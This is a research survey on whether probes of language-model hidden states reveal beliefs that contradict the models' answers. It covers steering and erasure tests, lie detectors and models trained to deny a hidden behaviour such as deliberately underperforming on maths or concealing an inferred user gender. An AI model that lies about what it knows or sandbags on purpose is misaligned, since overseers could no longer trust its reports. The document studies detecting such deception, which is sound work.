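
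Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal sign of the error. They tested only multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning. If the same holds for other probes, a high reading on an unfamiliar question would often accompany a firmly held mistake. A low reading would mean that the model's probabilities were spread over several options, so its answer might change if the question were asked again.

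## Information the probe can read but the model does not use

A probe could track truth itself and still read information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. For example, the uncle whose stock tips are always wrong gives a forecaster useful information, since the forecaster can reverse the tips. But as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the uncle buys stocks using only his own mistaken forecasts. If he says a stock will rise and the forecaster predicts that it will fall, the uncle isn't hiding a belief that it will fall.

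### Three conditions for representation

In the weakest sense of the word, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, whether or not the state affects behaviour. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person's heart rate, which represents how excited or anxious the person is. Anything a probe can decode counts as a representation by this standard.

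The philosopher Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a stricter standard with three conditions:

- Information: the hidden states carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a hidden state could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Levinstein and Herrmann apply these conditions to belief, with truth as the property. A successful probe shows only that the first condition is met. The reversed stock tips also meet the first condition but fail the second.

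Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Beliefs can be false in the same way, so if a model believes a misconception, a probe that read its belief would also give the wrong answer. A probe that stays accurate when the model answers wrongly might be reading a hidden true belief, but it might equally be reading information the model never used.

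*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain why a model fails. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about a model less general. But this tie is useful for interpreting probe-output disagreement. A model might use information about truth to continue an encyclopedia article but not to answer a yes/no question, and only its use in answering the question bears on the stated answer.

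### What the probe's training adds

The results with a fine-tuned GPT2-XL suggest that some of a probe's advantage over the model comes from labelled examples that the model never gets.

A powerful probe may even work out the property for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if hidden states preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough labels can learn any task from them. They tested this with probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of an early language model called ELMo. For comparison they built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. The model can't have learned tags that the researchers invented afterwards, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They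 define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the large network learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo had computed.

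A researcher could build a similar test for truth by giving each city a random label and testing the probe on new statements about the same cities. A probe that scored 90% on truth and 85% on the random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points.

Selectivity is an imperfect measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best method for a control task is memorisation, whereas real tagging must handle words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one, so the score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents high selectivity as a sign that hidden states encode a property. Even if that is right, high selectivity establishes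 only Harding's information condition.

### One set of failures, three readers

What a hidden state appears to contain also depends on the method used to read it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked language models 500 questions from PopQA and examined the cases where the model's top-scoring word token was not the start of the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B had 358 such failures. They looked for the correct answer in its middle layers with three readers:

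- The logit lens applies the model's own final step to an earlier hidden state, as if the computation ended there.
- The tuned reader first translates the hidden state into the form that the final layer uses.
- A trained probe learns from other questions to pick out correct answers.

A failure counts as "readable" if the first token of the correct answer scores higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to questions of the same type. For a question about someone's birthplace, the first token of the correct city must score higher than those of other people's birthplaces.

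The logit lens found 36.0% of Llama's failures readable, the tuned reader 42.5% and the trained probe 30.2%. A probe trained with a random candidate marked as correct found 12.6%, close to the one in nine expected if the nine candidates were in random order, so the trained probe does detect something about the correct answer. But only 13.4% of the failures were readable by all three methods. Although that is more than the 4.6% expected if the methods were independent, more than half of the failures the trained probe found readable were unreadable by at least one of the other two.

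"Readable" is also weaker than it sounds. A failure can count as readable even if the model's wrong answer scored higher than the correct one at every layer, because the other candidates don't have to include that wrong answer. Ruscio and Thompson say that readability should not be interpreted as belief.

They also tested whether readable answers were close to being the model's choice. They edited the final hidden state to give the correct token as much support as correct tokens typically have when the model succeeds. This put the correct token first in 84.9% of Llama's failures, but the full answer was then correct in only 38.0%. Using the logit lens, they paired readable and unreadable failures where the model had missed by similar margins. The edit worked on 75.2% of the readable failures and 91.5% of the unreadable ones, so readable answers were, if anything, harder to recover.

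### Erasing or shifting a direction

To test whether a model uses some information, Harding proposes removing it from the hidden state, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether performance gets worse. If the information lies along a direction u of length 1, researchers can erase it:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

They can also shift the hidden state along that direction by an amount α:

h′ = h + αu

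For h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), erasing the component of h along u gives (0, 4), and shifting h by −6 along u gives (−3, 4). A probe that reads only the first number, with a threshold at zero, would go from "true" to undecided after the erasure and from "true" to "false" after the shift. If the model's answer depends on the same number, the answer should change as well.

Ruscio and Thompson took readable failures and erased the correct answer's direction at the layer where it was most readable. The correct token's score relative to the wrong one fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points, compared with less than 0.1 when they erased a random direction. They caution that they still need to check how they selected some of these cases. If the result holds, the models did use the information, but other influences outweighed it. This differs from the uncle's situation, but it still doesn't require a hidden belief.

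#### Shifting truth directions

Marks and Tegmark shifted hidden states at the end of statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", then measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, they report

effect = (edited − false) / (true − false)

where "false" and "true" are the average differences for unedited false and true statements. If those are −0.6 and 0.6, and the edit moves false statements to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model treats false statements exactly as it treats true ones. The table gives results for LLaMA-2-13B with directions found in two sets of text, neither of which was about Spanish. The last column measures the opposite change, from true to false, in the same way.

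| Text used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

These strong effects show that the model's answers respond to directions a probe can find. But the two methods trained on city statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well and differed greatly in their effects, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the information the probe reads. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two methods' effects were much closer.

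#### Writing the probe's verdict into the model

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the same hidden states. The "knowledge probe" predicts the correct option, and the "prediction probe" predicts the option the model will choose. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B was 56.7% accurate, and its knowledge probe was 19.6 percentage points more accurate. On science and engineering exam questions, the knowledge probe was only 0.2 points more accurate than the model.

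Their method, KAPPA, edits a hidden state so that its scores on the prediction probe match its scores on the knowledge probe, and otherwise changes the state as little as possible. If the knowledge probe scores option B highest and the prediction probe scores option A highest, the edit pushes the model towards B. This made the models more accurate on a range of tests, and some of the gain carried over to free-text answers. Park and colleagues conclude that many errors come from a mismatch between what a model encodes and what it predicts, not from missing knowledge.

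KAPPA does improve the model's answers, but this is weak evidence that the model already believed what the probe predicts. KAPPA writes a prediction that the probe learned from labels into the directions that determine the answer. Any sufficiently accurate probe should improve the answers this way, whether or not the model was already using the information. Similarly, an uncle who agreed to trade on his nephew's reversed forecasts would make money, but that wouldn't show that he had believed the reversed forecasts all along.

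A probe may also learn from the labels how often each kind of answer is correct. On BBQ, a test of social bias, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. Llama chose it in only 13–27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38–51%. Park and colleagues suspect that the model overrides what it encodes because it prefers definite answers. But the probes could gain much of their advantage over Llama by learning from the labels that "undetermined" is often correct.

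### Playing a scholar from 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether a model's answers depend on truth directions when it plays a character. Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models played a European scholar living in 1500 and judged false statements that people believed at the time. They labelled 41% to 89% of these statements true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. Truth probe readings also moved towards "true".

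Erasing the truth directions removed only 0% to 13% of the role's effect on the model's answers. If the role changed those answers by changing what the model represents as true, the erasure should have removed most of the effect. For example, if the role raised endorsement from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that 60-point rise would still leave endorsement at about 57%.

Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The role seems to have changed the probe readings and the answers largely through separate mechanisms. If so, neither agreement nor disagreement between them is good evidence of whether one depends on the other. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a case of disagreement in which fine-tuning models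 to adopt a persona changed what they said but hardly changed the readings of truth probes.

Ghosh's result doesn't contradict Marks and Tegmark's. Shifting a hidden state tests whether a strong enough push along a direction can change the answer, while erasing the direction tests whether the answer relied on it. A large push can change the answer even along a direction that normally contributes little to it. The experiments also differ in their models and prompts. Ghosh used only linear probes and is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect.

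### Why a null result doesn't show that information is unused

A model may carry the same information in several places. Suppose a hidden state is (1, 1) for true statements and (−1, −1) for false ones, and the model answers according to the sign of the sum of the two numbers. A probe reads only the first number. Erasing that number leaves (0, 1) or (0, −1), so every answer stays the same, even though the model was using the first number, because the second carries the same information.

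The opposite mistake is to conclude from a drop in performance that the information is gone. If the model uses only the first number, erasing it destroys the model's performance, although a new probe could still read the second. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found such a case in a bracket-matching task. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a probe retrained afterwards did as well as before. The drop showed only that the model was sensitive to the deleted direction.

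Jayabahu's test of the model that lied to every rival about a secret bit had other limitations. A probe could read the true bit perfectly, yet pushing hidden states along its direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 conversations at any of four strengths. This limits the effect to about 0.3 percentage points at each strength. But the model already lied to rivals every time, so the test could detect only an increase in honesty. The pushes were also small, at most 8.6% of the typical size of a hidden state. Pushing in the same direction every time might encourage truthful answers when the bit is 1 and discourage them when it is 0, so Jayabahu also ran a version that chose the direction according to the true bit.

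### Side effects of a successful edit

An edit that changes the answer may do so by altering something other than the property it was aimed at, because, as Harding explains, the same hidden state carries information about many properties. Marks and Tegmark's results probably include an example. Edits using the direction that separated likely from unlikely text changed the model's answers substantially, even though probes trained on that text were poor at classifying truth in general. Likelihood and truth were correlated at 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so the edit may have worked by making a statement seem more or less likely.

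Comparing the edit with a random edit of the same size can rule out general damage to the model as the explanation for its effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) erased the direction of the correct token on 116 prompts that Minerva-7B had answered correctly. This removed the correct answer from 99 responses, while erasing a random direction removed it from three. The paper treats this result only as a check that the method works, because erasing a token's direction should remove the token. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) adds another comparison by erasing a direction that had already failed its validation tests.

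A large change in a probe's reading can leave most of a model's answers unchanged. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's hidden states into many components (features) and ranked them twice, by how closely they matched a truth probe and by how strongly they influenced the model's True/False answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing as many random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones did.

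The shared features clearly affect the answer, but nearly all the answers that changed went from True to False, whether or not False was correct. The edit worked like a change in the threshold for answering True. If it had been tested only on false statements that the model had called true, it would have seemed to reveal what the model really believed.

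## Cases in which a divergence has better support

Some differences between a probe's prediction and a model's answer remain after the main controls, including the small model-specific advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions. The strongest evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. One compares rival answers to the same question, which removes differences in question difficulty. The other uses models trained to act on a piece of information while denying that they have it.

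### Ranking the answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. A scoring method gives each candidate answer to a question a score. The researchers then pair every correct candidate with every wrong one and compute

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

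The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions of four types, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the reference answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct.

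One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
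| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. But its highest reading is 0.465, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would classify every candidate as wrong, including both correct ones. A perfect K therefore doesn't mean that the probe classifies the right answer as true.

The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative lead over the best external score averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Neither question difficulty nor a misplaced threshold can explain this lead, because neither affects how a score ranks the answers to one question.

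The size of the gap depended on which external score the researchers used. Asking the model to verify each answer gave the best external score in every combination, and it is the reason Llama's gap is so small. A second question can therefore recover some of the knowledge missing from a model's answers. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three, none of them trained on labelled answers as the probe was. A better external score might narrow the gap further.

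On about 7% of questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. However, the researchers had added that answer by hand, and it may have differed from the sampled ones in other ways. The probe was also unreliable at choosing among the sampled answers. Selecting its top-ranked answer raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while selecting a correct answer whenever one had been sampled would have raised it to 44.3%.

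Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison fits, but it also limits what the finding shows about hidden belief, because a person who can't recall a name and guesses wrongly isn't concealing the right one.

### Errors that a threshold doesn't explain

Villuri and colleagues traced most of Qwen3-0.6B's errors on their logic task to a misplaced threshold. The 4-billion-parameter model's threshold was about right, so its errors need another explanation. It was wrong on 82 of 1,200 arguments, and a probe trained on other argument structures gave the right verdict on 52 of those 82 (63.4%). Across all the arguments, the probe's AUROC was 0.010 higher than the logit margin's (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.019). The researchers describe what remains as "real but thin".

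The 52 recovered errors come only from arguments the model got wrong, so they need to be compared with the probe's errors on arguments the model got right. The probe was 95.0% accurate overall and made about 60 errors. The model also got 30 of those arguments wrong, which leaves about 30 that it got right. The two therefore disagreed on about 82 arguments. The probe was right on 52 of them, so always siding with it would have given the wrong answer in more than a third of the disagreements.

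If the errors had been independent, the probe would have missed about four of the model's 82 mistakes instead of 30. This much overlap is expected if the probe and the answer mostly reflect the same judgement, or if some of the arguments are hard for both the probe and the model.

### Popular misconceptions

The largest gaps appear on TruthfulQA. Both Cho and colleagues and Park and colleagues found that probes have a large lead there, but that it mostly disappears on some more ordinary question sets.

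One interpretation is that models have learned both the misconception and the correction, and repeat the misconception because people often do, which would be a real divergence. Another is that the probes learned what misconceptions look like in this dataset. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of the benchmark, reports that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. That cue alone gives an AUROC of about 0.60, and the true answers also tend to be longer and more hedged. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

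Two of Cho and colleagues' results support the second interpretation. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that is unlikely to have learned that many popular misconceptions are false. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also did poorly on three other datasets, averaging 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model.

Other results suggest that the probe detects knowledge. Length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and the probe still reached 0.926 on paraphrased answers it hadn't seen, although a paraphrase can keep an opening "No". In models with at least a billion parameters, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.97, well above GPT-2's score. Pushing Qwen2-7B's hidden states along the probe's direction also changed its answers. The error rate was 61% at one extreme and 52% at the other, while random directions changed it by less than a percentage point.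 However, a push towards cautious, contradicting answers would also reduce errors on a test where the true answers have that style.

Features typical of misconceptions probably account for much of the gap in the smallest models and some of it in the larger ones. TruthfulQA alone can't show how much of the rest comes from beliefs that contradict the models' answers, because its true and false answers differ in style as well as truth.

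### Why known cases are scarce

In all of these studies, researchers start with a gap between the probe and the model's answer and ask whether a contrary belief explains it. Researchers can also start with models that are known to believe the opposite of what they say and check whether a probe detects that belief. Smith and colleagues argue that such cases are hard to obtain, for three main reasons.

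A false statement can be a conditioned response, as it probably was for the model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. It can also be role-play. When a test prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it described its ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction.

The third problem is that a prompt can change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. A probe that found no lie there would be right, but a test that labelled the answer as a lie would count the probe's result as a miss.

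### Models that use a fact and deny it

In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build cases with better evidence of belief. They trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each model had a hidden behaviour that it mentioned in its written reasoning but denied in its answers. For example, some treated the user as a woman, and others deliberately did badly on maths questions asked in English.

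When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, one model reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine forms. When the user asked directly about her gender, the model reasoned that it knew her gender and should deny it, then answered that it had no information. The control questions were about things on which the model had no hidden belief, such as the user's age, so the same kind of denial was honest.

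The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. That reasoning could have been a learned script, because they had trained the models on it, so they also tested some of the models in unfamiliar situations. Gender models based on the older Qwen version applied the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer version did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

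They compared three detectors that use hidden states or output probabilities. The Apollo probe, based on a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, reads the answer itself. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's yes or no when asked whether it has just lied. The third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives medians for lies that a prompt told the models to tell and for the trained lies:

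| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detectors missed many of the divergences for which the researchers had the best evidence. This was partly because of the thresholds, which the researchers had set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary responses. The Apollo probe ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold was wrong for these models.

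The causes also differed between detectors. When the researchers prompted untrained models to show the gender behaviour, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did badly, so this kind of lie seems hard for them to detect however the model acquired it. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that training the behaviour into the model caused the probe's decline.

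Earlier tests had given similar results. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collected prompted and trained lies and, according to Cooney and colleagues, found near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings. Cooney and colleagues doubt that such results can be taken at face value, because they surveyed seven families of existing trained models and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One model, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations.

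### The circularity of verifying a belief

A fourth detector in the study, another language model that read both the written reasoning and the answer, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues caution that this result is partly due to selection, because they kept only the lies that were visible in the reasoning, which favours a detector that reads it.

To label any false answer as a lie, researchers have to establish that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can detect. Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies and researchers can verify 600 of them from its reasoning. A judge that catches 90% of those 600 and none of the others would catch 90% of the lies in the test set but only 54% of all the lies.

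Other ways of verifying a belief have the same difficulty. If researchers establish the belief with a probe, they can't use those cases as an independent test of probes. If they infer it from the model's answers in another setting, they have to assume that the belief carried over. They can also train the belief into the model, but Smith and colleagues point out that such training sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible, and that checking whether it worked again requires verifying what the model believes.

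This circularity can bias results in either direction. Labelling conditioned responses as lies lowers a good detector's score, because the detector correctly finds no contrary belief behind them. Leaving out well-hidden lies inflates the score of a poor detector.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, shows how uncertain the labels can be. The researchers asked models questions neutrally and again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the doubtful labels came from tests of whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Adding the user's opinion sometimes moved answers at random, towards that opinion or away from it, and the researchers had originally labelled the moves towards it as lies.

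They then trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, without using probes. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. One explanation they offer is that the models had no access to the reasons for some of their answers. In one test, a star next to a wrong option led a model to choose it, and the model then gave a reason that didn't mention the star. It may have invented a plausible reason without knowing the real one, rather than hiding what it knew.

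### A probe that separates a lie from an honest denial

The best evidence so far that a probe can detect a trained lie comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They avoided much of the labelling problem in training by using mostly statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so the falsehood can be identified from the transcript. They collected 163,016 transcripts, with equal numbers of true and false cases and controls for length. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens, whereas Cooney and colleagues' probes read a single layer.

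Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes are also highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes did badly.

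Surface cues can't easily explain this result. Neither can the probe's power, because even a very flexible probe couldn't tell from the denial alone which model had the goal. A more serious alternative explanation is that the probe detects familiarity. The lying model saw its goal throughout training, so its hidden states might mark the topic as familiar without marking the denial as false. The researchers often score a conversation by the difference between the probe's readings after "Yes" and after "No", which would cancel a signal that depended only on the topic. They also assume that a model holds a belief if it could not have done well in training without it, and Smith and colleagues' doubts about trained beliefs apply to that assumption.

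The difference between the two sets of probes matters most when a probe finds nothing. Suppose 10% of a model's denials are lies. A detector that catches 5% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, the same as the Apollo probe's on the trained models. If it doesn't flag a denial, the chance that the denial is a lie falls only from 10% to 9.6%. With the rates from the hidden-goal test, that chance falls to 0.7%. Agreement between a probe and an answer is therefore evidence of honesty only if the probe has caught known lies of the same kind. A flag raises the chance of a lie to 36% with the first detector and 78% with the second, so even the second would be wrong about roughly one flagged denial in five.

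## Controls for a claim that a model states one thing and represents another

Researchers who find that a probe contradicts a model's answers can test for confounds, starting with the tests that are easiest to run, because these often make the rest unnecessary. Interpreting some later tests also requires the results of earlier ones. For example, showing that a model uses a direction is weak evidence about belief if the direction tracks answer length.

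Researchers should also decide in advance which results would support their claim. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* when they transferred directions from one model to another. Directions for detecting a concept transferred better than directions for changing a model's output in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria they had set beforehand.

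### Fix the proposition, context and format

The researcher first writes down the exact statement, all the text before it, the permitted answers and the token at which the probe reads. The probe's reading and the model's answer should come from the same run because, as Smith and colleagues argue, a prompt can change what a model believes.

A model's answer later in a conversation doesn't reliably show what it represented earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* illustrates this with a game in which a model secretly picks a number, replies only "DONE" and reveals the number several turns later. If researchers turn off random sampling until the final answer, every run is in the same state when the model is asked for the number. If one run then answers 7 and another answers 3, the model can't have settled on those different numbers beforehand.

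The wording around the statement needs its own control. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) found that when two sources in a prompt disagreed, words for "false" became much more probable in the model's middle layers. The researchers then kept the template but made the sources agree. The template alone raised that probability by a factor of roughly 250 to 3,000 compared with plain factual prompts, while the conflict added only about a factor of ten. When they let the model write 12 more tokens, it often stated the supposedly suppressed verdict. Both checks are easy to run and can remove a disagreement before anyone studies the probe.

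### Measure the answer more than once

The next step is to record each item's logit margin, or estimate it from repeated samples, and refit the margin's cutoff on other items. The probe's threshold may need refitting too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* moved a probe from plain text to chat format and found that its direction still worked but its readings shifted as a group.

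The researcher then repeats the question with several wordings, both orders of the options, and a second pair of answer labels, and also asks for a free-text answer. A disagreement counts only if the model gives the same answer every time and both the probe and the model are confident.

Sampling can produce apparent deceit even in a trivial system. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a hypothetical system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of its runs contain a trade followed by a denial, although the two decisions are independent. The way a model's scores rank the possible answers is therefore better evidence than any single sampled answer.

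### Test what the probe reads

The probe should outperform a classifier given only the answer text, a classifier given only the question, and a probe trained on shuffled labels. Villuri and colleagues compared their probe's AUROC of 0.964 with 0.759 for word overlap between premises and conclusion and 0.642 for a separate text encoder. They chose the layer using only training data. They treated each argument structure as one unit when computing confidence intervals, because 20 versions of the same argument are not independent tests.

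A probe on another model's hidden states provides a further baseline. In the same experiment, a probe on Phi-3.5's states reached an AUROC of 0.990, so reading the verdict did not require information private to Qwen. To support the claim that a model recognises its own mistakes, a probe on its states has to do better than a probe on the other model's states on questions that only one of the two models gets right. Ashuach and colleagues warn against training on those questions alone, because a probe could then predict whether the other model is right and reverse that prediction.

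The next control is to test the probe on whole topics, tasks and formats left out of its training. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) offers a useful design. It used a model's forced choices to determine the model's position on moral questions, then trained probes to predict whether a request for help agreed with that position. Probes trained on one way of framing the request worked on the other two, and probes trained on one subject worked on others. The labels came from the model's answers, so these probes were trained on its stated view instead of the truth.

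Every statement needs a negated version. The probe's probabilities for the two versions should add up to about 1, and each should be right on labelled items.

Next, the researcher builds cases in which truth differs from the other properties the probe might be detecting. These can be simple. To separate truth from obedience, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses a prompt that asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compares "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. Another prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The paper also places true and false answers under the same role-play prompt, because otherwise a probe could distinguish them from the prompt alone.

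A claim about belief also needs to be tested on cases where the model is sincerely wrong. A probe that reads the model's view should give the same wrong answer. Such cases can be scarce. When Lu replaced Yes and No with neutral labels, one model rejected only 13 correct answers in its test set, and another rejected only four.

### Test whether the model uses it

A researcher might push hidden states along the probe's weights, see no change in the answers, and conclude that the model doesn't use the information. Sadeghi and Becker show why this test is weak. They compared a range of directions given by

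w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, such as true and false answers. Σ describes how the states vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. A small λ gives a direction suited to detecting the concept, and a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ.

Suppose true and false statements differ on average by 1 in the first number of the hidden state and not at all in the second. Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best probe points along (1, −0.9), because subtracting most of the second number cancels noise that the two share. Pushing a state in that direction also changes the second number, even though its average is the same for true and false statements. A push along (1, 0), which is 42° away, may be better.

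In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was never the one that best changed the output, which lay closer to the difference between the class means (Δμ). Researchers should therefore test interventions along Δμ as well as the probe's weights, and compare both with random directions.

The pushes being compared must also be matched in strength, because a stronger push changes more. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted each push until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same average amount. They caution that the pushes could still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

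An effect found across all errors may be nearly absent from the confident ones, which are the ones a claim of hidden belief concerns. Pushing the models towards "unknown" made them decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions they had answered wrongly but inconsistently, and only 2 to 5 points more often on questions where they kept repeating the same wrong answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing whether a model uses the representation outside true/false questions. If researchers push the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, a model choosing what to take out in the rain should become less likely to pick the umbrella. The right prediction isn't always so clear, since true beliefs help a model trying to deceive as well as one trying to be accurate.

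### Validate on known cases

Finally, the researcher tests the whole procedure on lies and honest denials of the same kind. Cooney and colleagues divide the evidence that a model holds a belief into evidence from its behaviour, from its internal states, and from how researchers gave it the belief. The check should not change the belief. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably won't change it, but supplying part of the answer might.

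A probe's threshold needs checking even in published work. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the Apollo probe, they found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies the probe caught at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

### The controls in one table

| Confound | Control | Counts for divergence | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context or template | One context for both measurements; same template without the conflict | The gap needs the conflict | The template alone produces it |
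| Shifted threshold | Cutoffs refitted on other items | The answer stays on the wrong side | The disagreement disappears |
| Unsteady answer | Several wordings and repeated samples | Both sides stay confident | Either is near 50% or changes |
| Surface cues | Answer-text classifier; shuffled labels | The probe clearly beats both | The text classifier does as well |
| Item difficulty | Question-only classifier; another model's states | The model's own states do better where the models differ | The other model's states do as well |
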